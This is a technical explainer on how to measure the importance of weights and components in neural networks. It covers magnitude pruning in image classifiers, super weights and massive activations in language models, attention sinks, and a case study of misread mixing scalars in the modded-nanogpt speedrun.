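Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested whether the largest weights matter most in three image classifiers (LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50). By "neuron" they mean a single weight. They zeroed weights one at a time, ranked them by how much accuracy was lost, and compared that ranking with a ranking by magnitude. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the top tenths of the two rankings shared slightly more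 than 25 per cent of their weights. Chance would give about 10 per cent, so magnitude was somewhat informative about importance, but most of the weights that mattered most were not among the largest tenth.

They then altered a whole tenth of the weights at once. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy ResNet-18 lost on CIFAR-10.

| Change to the weights | Largest tenth | Second tenth | Smallest tenth | Random tenth |
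|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 45.2 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Subtract a constant | 38.4 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Multiply by a constant | 74.4 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

Multiplication changes large weights more than small ones, which partly explains the last row. Addition and subtraction change all weights by the same amount, so they provide better evidence that the network is more sensitive to its largest weights.

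In the last experiment, Chen, Yin and colleagues permanently set a tenth of the weights to zero and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. The ResNets recovered unless the removed tenth was the one with the largest weights. In that case, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near chance, according to the results section, although the abstract gives an accuracy loss of only 10 to 20 per cent. The lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1 per cent. The networks recovered almost fully after losing other parts of the largest tenth.

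The narrow band may reflect differences between layers. The ranking covers the whole network, and layers with few inputs often have larger weights. The first convolution of a standard ResNet-18 has 9,408 weights, about 0.08 per cent of the total, so removing a similar number of very large weights could disable much of one small layer. Chen, Yin and colleagues leave a layer-by-layer analysis to future work. They warn that removing a single weight from a ResNet changes accuracy by little more than noise, and report no variance estimates.

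Magnitude can therefore help find a group of sensitive weights in networks like these, but it is a poor way to rank individual weights.

### Super weights

In some language models, one weight matters more than thousands of others combined. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call it a super weight in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. Removing one from Llama-7B did more damage than removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight.

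| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy, seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, its large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The 35 per cent average overstates the model's remaining ability, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 0.5 per cent. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0 per cent.

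All the super weights that Yu and colleagues found were in W_down, the last matrix of a feed-forward layer, and most were in early layers. In Llama-7B, the super weight connects hidden neuron 7,003 of the third layer to channel 3,968 of the residual stream. On certain tokens the neuron's activation is already unusually large, and the super weight amplifies it into a massive activation, an entry of the stream that can be thousands of times as large as a typical one. Removing the super weight reduced this entry by 75 per cent.

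Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the neuron's activation is so large. A hidden neuron in a Llama-type layer multiplies two weighted sums of the same normalised vector n, after passing one of them through a smooth function. For the tokens concerned, that function returns nearly the same number it receives. The two sets of weights also point in almost the same direction s, so the neuron approximately squares the projection of n onto s. The layer then adds to the affected channel

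λ·(s·n)² = λ·d·cos²θ

where λ is a fixed gain, s has length 1, d is the number of channels and θ is the angle between s and n. The second form holds because n has length √d once the gains are folded. With d = 4,096, a cosine of 0.1 gives 41λ and a cosine of 0.9 gives 3,318λ. A ninefold increase in alignment thus produces an 81-fold increase in the output, which explains why only a few tokens have massive activations.

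Several channels can respond to the same direction s, and they then become large together in nearly fixed proportions. Yu and colleagues' list of super weights fits this account, since the six in Phi-3-mini belong to only two hidden neurons, each of which writes to the same three channels. The two studies used different methods, but both traced the massive activations to the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the fourth layer of Llama 2 13B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer.

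In mixture-of-experts models, massive activations may come from an entire expert. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identified a very small set of experts that are crucial to inference, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such work traced massive activations to these experts.

After a massive activation appears, the residual stream carries it through the middle layers, whose additions to that channel are usually 100 to 1,000 times smaller. One or a few late layers (the second-to-last layer in Llama 2 7B) then add a value of similar size and opposite sign. Measuring only the final stream vector would therefore miss the massive activation, but splitting that vector into contributions could reveal two enormous terms that nearly cancel.

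The massive activation accounts for only part of a super weight's effect. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the activation, the model regained a little over 40 per cent of its lost accuracy. This figure may be too high, because the restored model's reported scores on two of the seven tasks match the original model's to the second decimal place, which would be very unlikely for a model with a perplexity of 721. On the other five tasks, it regained about 31 per cent. The super weight also multiplies its neuron's activation on every other token, and restoring one activation doesn't restore those products.

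### Finding a super weight

A search by activations needs only one prompt.

1. Run the model and record the inputs and outputs of W_down in every layer.
2. Find a layer where both contain an entry far larger than in other layers.
3. Take the column number of the weight from the position of the large input and its row number from the position of the large output.
4. Set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the largest activations have shrunk substantially.
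5. Measure the loss with each candidate removed, since a spike alone doesn't prove that the model needs the weight.

The first four steps are Yu and colleagues' procedure, which found no more than three super weights in most of the models they examined. The fifth is the test that established the damage in Llama-7B. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) examines whether one prompt is enough. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 texts tested, which suggests that the choice of prompt matters little in that model.

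They also repeated the removal experiment. In the first three rows below, they zeroed positions they attribute to Yu and colleagues. In the remaining rows, they zeroed the two largest weights in W_down.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
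| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 12.21 | 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 24.08 | 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 9.51 | 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |

Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B did no harm, even though they are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. A large magnitude is therefore not enough to make a weight critical. The paper is inconsistent about how it selected the OLMo weights. Its methods section describes a ranking by magnitude, while the results refer to positions published by Yu and colleagues.

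Subramanian and colleagues go further and state that removing super weights doesn't damage every language model. Their experiment can't establish this because they didn't search the Qwen, Gemma and newer Llama models for activation spikes, and these models may have super weights that are not among their largest weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found massive activations that start in early feed-forward layers of larger Qwen2.5 models, but those activations could still depend on several weights, none of them critical alone. Gemma 2 is a separate case because its output normalisation limits how large a single entry can become.

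A weight can also be important to the finished model but a poor target for further training. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 selected super-weight positions in OLMo-1B, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7 to 26.3 per cent, about chance. Training the same number of random positions in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2 per cent, although they ran this control only once. They attribute the drop to the loss curving much more steeply along these weights, as expected when their inputs are so large.

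### Massive activations and normalisation

A massive activation can influence a layer while passing little information to it. Suppose a stream vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and all the others equal to 1 or −1. Its RMS is about 15.7, so RMSNorm turns the large entry into 63.9 and each of the others into 0.064 or −0.064. Without the large entry, the others would have stayed at about 1 or −1.

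If the gain on the large channel is 1, that channel makes up 99.6 per cent of the normalised vector's squared length. The vector is then almost the same for any text, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues compare it to an implicit parameter. Attention heads can use it as a fixed target. Many heads put most of their attention weight on one token, called an attention sink, which is usually the first token, regardless of its content. The sink's value vector tends to be short, so a head with little to add can attend to it, as BERT's heads seem to do with separators. The massive activation affects the output by changing how much attention the other tokens receive.

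A channel with a very small gain can still strongly affect the other channels. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, studied channels that are large on nearly every token. In one model, most normalisation gains were close to 1, but the gain on such a channel fell as low as 0.004. In the example, that gain would reduce the entry of 63.9 to 0.26. Ranking channels by their gains would put this one last, and setting its gain to zero would change little. But setting its activation to zero before the normalisation would make all the other entries about 16 times as large.

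Qiu and colleagues call this outlier-driven rescaling. It resembles the effect of entropy neurons on the final normalisation, but it occurs throughout the network. Qiu and colleagues trained versions of a 2-billion-parameter model to test whether models need it.

| Version | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Stream clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Stream clipped at 100 | – | training failed |
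| Normalisation replaced by a separate function of each entry | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention and a gate after each normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

Preventing large activations made the ordinary model worse or stopped it from training. Models with explicit gates had smaller activations and slightly lower losses. With gated attention, even clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. The model seems to benefit from the rescaling, which gates can provide without extreme values. The differences in loss are small except in the version without normalisation, and Qiu and colleagues leave open why rescaling helps. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also report that they could suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without harming language modelling.

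### How massive activations arise in training

A pre-norm layer receives only the normalised stream, so the forward computation does little to explain why a token's vector grows so long. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the explanation in backpropagation. When many later tokens attend to the first token, their gradients flow back to it through the same attention weights. If 1,000 tokens each attend to the first token with a weight of 0.5 and have the same gradient g, the first token's value vector receives a gradient of 500g. In the models they measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

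Normalisation can reduce this gradient because backpropagation through RMSNorm divides it by roughly the RMS of the input. If the first token's stream has an RMS of 100 instead of 1, a gradient of 500g shrinks to about 5g. On this account, massive activations protect training from the gradients that attention sinks concentrate on one token.

To test the explanation, Chen, Lin and Yao added a factor that weakens the gradient through short value vectors, such as those of the sink token. Massive activations became much smaller, but the attention sinks remained. The factor also shortened the value vectors in the forward pass, so they trained another version that changed only the gradients. Massive activations shrank by a similar amount, which is good evidence that gradients help cause them. They trained only Llama-type models with up to 1 billion parameters, and they don't rule out other causes,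 such as the optimiser or the data.

Which channel dominates seems to be arbitrary. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in random seed. None of the three largest channels in one run was among the three largest in another. Weight decay influences how large the activations become, with the peak roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient. Without decay, the researchers saw no peak during the period they observed.

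Removing the largest channel from the sink token's vector in a model with 51 million parameters changed the token's RMS by only about 5 per cent, because many other channels were also large. The gradient depended on the channels' combined size, not on any particular channel, so an experiment that removes only the largest one can miss most of the effect. This result may not carry over to models trained for longer, such as Pythia-410M, where a few channels end up far larger than all the others.

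## A full measurement on learned mixing scalars

Some networks multiply each of two vectors by a learned scalar and add the results. The scalars can look like measures of how much each vector contributes. A participant in a public training project read them as percentages, used them to predict which connections could be removed with little harm to the model's performance, and then trained models without those connections.

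The project, modded-nanogpt, is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. On its smaller track, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 2 minutes and 20 seconds by October 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The case below comes from the medium track, where the target loss is 2.92. The model in this case had 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, and took about 24 minutes to train.

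### What the scalars mix

An attention layer computes a value vector v for each token from the residual stream. In six layers of this model, it also looks up a second vector e in a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This second vector, the value embedding, depends only on the token and is the same in every sentence. The layer then computes

v_new = a·v + b·e

and uses v_new wherever ordinary attention would use v. Training adjusts a and b separately for each layer. There are only three tables, so layers 0 and 13 share one, as do layers 1 and 14 and layers 2 and 15. The other attention layers have the scalar a but no value embedding, and layer 7 has no attention at all.

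Two more sets of scalars act on the residual stream. Before each layer, the model replaces the stream x with λ·x + μ·x₀, where x₀ is the original input embedding. At three points it also adds an earlier state of the stream, multiplied by a scalar s that starts at 1. These skip connections run from layer 2 to layer 11, from 4 to 10 and from 6 to 9.

A later post by Sebastian Müller, who publishes as snimu, includes code in which the model normalises the input embedding before mixing it in but adds the value embedding without normalising it. The code is simplified, so anyone repeating the analysis should first check the full version for further normalisation steps.

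### The reading of August 2025

Müller's *modded-nanogpt: Analyzing value-embedding-, UNet-, and x0-lambdas* (2025) plots the scalars over one training run. He scaled each pair so that the absolute values summed to 1, which makes the value embedding's share |b| / (|a| + |b|). The last column below, calculated from his shares, gives the ratio ‖e‖ / ‖v‖ at which the two terms would have equal norms.

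| Layers | Share from the scalars | Norm ratio for equal terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | about 10% | 9 |
| 13, 14 | about 25% | 3 |
| 15 | about 45% | 1.2 |

Müller concluded that the value embeddings seemed to have little impact on the first few layers, at least numerically. He added that they might still stabilise training or make a small but useful difference.

In the layers without value embeddings, a ended at about 6 or 7. That number has no clear meaning by itself because, if nothing normalises v, dividing a by 6 and multiplying the value matrix by 6 leaves the output unchanged. The same applies to b and the table, except that two layers share each table, so rescaling it changes both of their b values by the same factor. The ratio between the b of layer 2 and the b of layer 15 therefore stays the same. It correctly compares how much of the same vector e each layer adds to its values,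 but it doesn't measure how much that matters relative to v.

For the skip connections, the final scalars were about 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. Müller halved them and interpreted the results as the model skipping the layers in between by 20, 25 and 15 per cent. The formula he used for the value embeddings would instead give 29, 33 and 23 per cent. Both conversions treat the two vectors as equally long. Müller noted that the middle layers could make up for the skipping by producing longer outputs, and that he had not measured their norms.

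The vectors also overlap, because the stream at layer 11 already contains most of what it held after layer 2. Ignoring the other scalars, a skip of 0.4 raises the weight of that early part from 1 to 1.4 and leaves the weight of the layers in between at 1.

Layer 0 is an extreme case of overlap. The stream there is still the input embedding, so the model computes (λ + μ)·x₀. Only the sum of the scalars affects the output, so the split between them is arbitrary.

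### The removals of October 2025

The shares suggested to Müller that removing the value embeddings from the early layers would do little harm. In October 2025 he reported that this was wrong. He had trained new models, each with the value embedding removed from one layer while the other layer of the pair still used the table. All of these models did worse than the baseline. Removing the embedding from layer 2 did the most harm, followed by layers 13, 14, 15, 0 and 1.

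Layer 2 had a share of about 10 per cent, yet removing the embeddings from it did the most damage "by far". Layer 15, which had the largest share, came fourth. The rank correlation between share and damage is 0.19 over the six layers. It rises to 0.63 without layer 2, because removing the embeddings from layers 0 and 1 did the least damage. With so few points, neither correlation is strong evidence, but together they show that the disagreement comes mostly from layer 2.

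The evidence for that layer's position is weak. Müller generally ran each variant once and warned that random noise was a big factor. The same post lists the final losses of 37 runs of another version of the model, which range from 2.9173 to 2.9212 with a standard deviation of about 0.0009. With that much noise, two runs of the same design differ by more than 0.0013 about a third of the time. If the removals had no effect, a single baseline run would still have a lower loss than all six others one time in seven.

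Other results make it more likely that the early value embeddings help. Removing them from both layers 0 and 1 was worse than removing them from only one, and removing them from layer 2 as well was worse still. Moving them one layer later also hurt, and two layers later hurt more. In a better-replicated test, Müller added two tables, which extended the value embeddings to layers 3, 4, 11 and 12. The new version reached the target about 21 seconds sooner on average, based on 37 runs of the new version and 28 of the baseline.

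Because Müller retrained the model for each removal, the results also don't show how much a finished network relies on its value embeddings. Layers 2 and 15 share a table, so without the connection to layer 2, the table learns only from layer 15. Any loss may therefore come from a change in what layer 15 receives.

### How a small scalar can hide a large term

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a = 6 and b = 0.6, so the value embedding's share is 0.6/6.6, or 9 per cent. The vector v has norm 1, and the norm of e varies.

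| Norm of e | Norm of a·v | Norm of b·e | Value embedding's share of the two norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 9% |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 30 | 6 | 18 | 75% |

If e has ten times the norm of v, the two terms are equally large. The scalars are the same in every row.

This example shows only that Müller's percentages are compatible with layer 2 value embeddings of any norm. It doesn't explain his result, because he did not report the norms of v and e.

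The wording in the literature encourages the mistake. Kang (2026), in *Memory Attention*, writes the mixture as (1 − λ)·v + λ·e and describes λ as controlling the embedding's contribution. That is true, but at λ = 0.1 the embedding contributes 10 per cent only if the two vectors have equal norms and compatible directions. Kang's design partly avoids this problem by normalising the looked-up vector before adding it.

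### Mixing factors over many layers

Each scalar on the residual stream multiplies everything that earlier layers have written, so their effects compound across layers. A contribution that passes through ten layers with λ = 0.9 keeps 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of its size, while one written just before the last of those layers keeps 0.9.

The input embedding behaves differently because the model adds it again at every layer. If c is its total coefficient in the stream, each mixing step changes it to

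c_new = λ·c + μ

With λ = 0.9, μ = 0.1 and a starting value of 1, c stays at 1 at every layer. After ten layers, 0.35 of it comes from the starting value carried through the stream and 0.65 from the ten additions. Someone reading the scalars would see a share of 10 per cent at every layer. But the embedding has kept its full weight, while contributions from ten layers back have shrunk to about a third of theirs.

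Factors slightly above 1 have the opposite effect. Wang's *Nanochat* describes a later training project that uses value embeddings, in which the factors on the stream are initially set to 1.15 in the first layer and fall evenly to 1.05 in the last. Over 24 layers their product is almost 10, so before training begins, the earliest vectors have nearly ten times the weight they would have in a plain sum.

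Negative factors are even harder to interpret one at a time. In Müller's run of August 2025, λ became negative late in training at layers 8 and 15. A vector written before layer 8 changes sign twice and reaches the output with its original sign, while a vector written between the two layers arrives reversed. Skip connections into layers 9, 10 and 11 also carry part of the early signal past the first reversal. The two routes then carry the same vector with opposite signs, so their contributions can partly cancel. To find the coefficient of an early vector, an analyst has to multiply the scalars along each route and add up the products.

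If a normalisation step follows the sum and nothing else uses the sum, only the ratio of the two mixing scalars matters, because doubling both changes nothing. In a pre-norm layer, the sum also continues along the stream. The ratio is still enough to describe the layer's input, but not the size of its output relative to the stream, which halves when λ and μ both double.

### Scalars on vectors of known size

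Scalars are easier to compare when the network normalises both vectors first. Müller (2025), in *modded nanogpt backout*, added such a mixture just before the final matrix:

0.802·norm(x) − 0.279·norm(x₁₁)

Here x is the final stream vector and x₁₁ is the stream after layer 11. The scalars are averages over 22 runs and varied little between them. The two terms therefore have RMS values of 0.802 and 0.279.

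They still aren't shares, because x contains much of x₁₁. With an illustrative cosine of 0.5 between the two vectors, the projection shares of the two terms in their sum would be 107 and −7 per cent. Layer 11's scalar also depends on the other terms in the sum, and it turned positive on average when Müller mixed in the states of several layers. Regression coefficients of correlated variables change in the same way when the analyst adds another variable.

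Müller interprets the negative scalar as the model removing information that helps later layers but harms the final prediction. In one test, he kept the formula but blocked the gradient that flows through the new connection to layer 11, and the benefit disappeared. He found this hard to interpret because it could fit either his explanation or its opposite. But the test does show that a connection can be valuable because of how it changes training, which you can't learn from the scalar's value in the finished model.

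Another test fixed the first scalar at 1, and the loss got worse. Müller attributes this to the larger size of the output vector, because the second scalar could have adjusted to keep the ratio the same. But the second scalar settled between −0.52 and −0.58, whereas keeping the original ratio would have required −0.35. Both the ratio and the size changed, so the test doesn't separate their effects on the loss.

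A contribution can also be small by any measure and still be useful. On the contest's smaller track, the model adds a fraction of the previous token's embedding to each token's embedding. The fraction averages only 0.07, and both embeddings come from the same table, so their norms should be similar and the added term should be small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that this addition saves 1.5 seconds, about 1 per cent of the training time.

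The size of a learned scalar can also agree with the effect of removing the component it multiplies. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, trained a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters. In the last four layers, they mixed the ordinary value vector with one computed from the token's input embedding alone. The learned scalars gave the second vector much more weight, and in several layers the scalar on the ordinary one went towards zero. They then trained the model without the ordinary vector in those layers. The validation loss was 0.845 bits per byte with or without it, compared with 0.854 for standard attention.

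The scalars may have been more reliable here because both vectors came from normalised inputs and passed through the same value matrix, which makes a large difference in norm less likely. But another of their models gives reason not to rely on this. When the ordinary vector was the only source of values in the last four layers, its scalar still went to zero or below, but the loss rose only from 0.854 to 0.858. Either other matrices grew to compensate or attention was of little use in these layers, and we can't tell which from the scalar.

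### The measurement that would settle it

The methods from the earlier sections can provide the missing evidence about Müller's value embeddings. The measurement requires the finished models and new training runs.

1. Save the complete models from at least five baseline runs with different random seeds. Check the full code for any normalisation of v or e.
2. On held-out text, record the norms of a·v and b·e for every token and head, along with the cosine between them. Report medians and treat the first token separately.
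3. Record both terms again after attention and the output matrix W_O. Attention weights depend on queries and keys, not on values, so the output splits exactly into a·W_O·A·v and b·W_O·A·e, where A stands for the attention-weighted sum. Kang uses the same kind of split. Compare each part with the residual stream by its relative norm and projection share.
4. In the finished models, replace e with its average over the text, one layer at a time, and measure the change in loss. Use this as the main baseline, then repeat with zero and with the value embedding of another token.
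5. Make the same replacements in layers 0 and 1 together, in all three early layers, and in each pair that shares a table, to check for redundancy.
6. Multiply b by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 while keeping a fixed. If the loss curve is a parabola with its minimum at 1, halving b costs a quarter as much as removing the term. A very different result would show that small changes don't predict removal.
7. Retrain the model without the value embedding in each of the six layers, using many seeds. Do this once with shared tables and once with a separate table for every layer, and compare each set with its own complete baseline.

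The number of seeds for the last step follows from the noise. To detect a difference δ between two averages, each version needs about

n = 2·(z₁ + z₂)²·(σ/δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The constants z₁ and z₂ set the tolerance for false alarms and for missed differences. With σ = 0.0009, δ = 0.001, an 80 per cent chance of detection and an allowance for six comparisons (z₁ = 2.64, z₂ = 0.84), n is about 20. Seven versions with shared tables would take 140 runs, or about 56 hours on the eight GPUs. A difference of 0.002 would need only five runs per version. The replacements in finished models need fewer seeds because they compare each model with itself on the same text.

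The possible explanations for the result in layer 2 predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Size of b·e in layer 2 | Replacing e in the finished model | Retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value embeddings are long | Similar to a·v or larger | Loss rises clearly | Loss rises |
| Later layers depend on a small signal | Much smaller than a·v | Loss rises clearly | Loss rises |
| The connection mainly helps training | Any | Loss hardly changes | Loss rises |
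| Layer 15 benefits from the shared table | Any | Little change in layer 2, more in layer 15 | Loss rises only with shared tables |
| The original ranking was noise | Any | Layer 2 does not stand out | Layer 2 is no longer the worst |

More than one explanation may hold. The first two differ only in the recorded norms, so removal alone, even with 20 seeds, would not show whether Müller had misjudged the term's size from the scalars or whether a small term had a large effect. If the loss rises in the finished model but not after retraining, the model uses the value embedding but can learn to do without it.

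In nanochat, step 2 would also have to record the gate, which takes the place of b. The gate is three times a sigmoid of part of the stream, so it varies by token and head. According to the project's log, as cited by Wang, every attempt to reduce the capacity of the value embeddings made the model worse. This is further evidence that the embeddings are useful, but it comes from retraining and doesn't show how large a signal they add.

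### Which measure for which question

| Question | Measure | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| What factor does the network store? | Nominal value | Can change when the network's function does not |
| How large a signal does the component add? | Relative norm and projection share | Ignores what later layers do with the signal |
| How much does it add to a logit directly? | Attribution or exact direct effect | Leaves out effects through later layers |
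| How does the output respond to a small change? | Gradient times value | Can be far wrong for removal, especially under saturation |
| What does the finished network lose without it? | Replacement with a stated baseline | Depends on the baseline and can miss redundancy |
| How does the output depend on its strength? | Gain sweep | Large factors create signals unlike those in training |
| How should components share a joint effect? | Shapley value | Costly, and the same for redundant and jointly necessary parts |
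| Does training need it? | Retraining without it, over many seeds | Other parts adapt, and noise can hide small differences |
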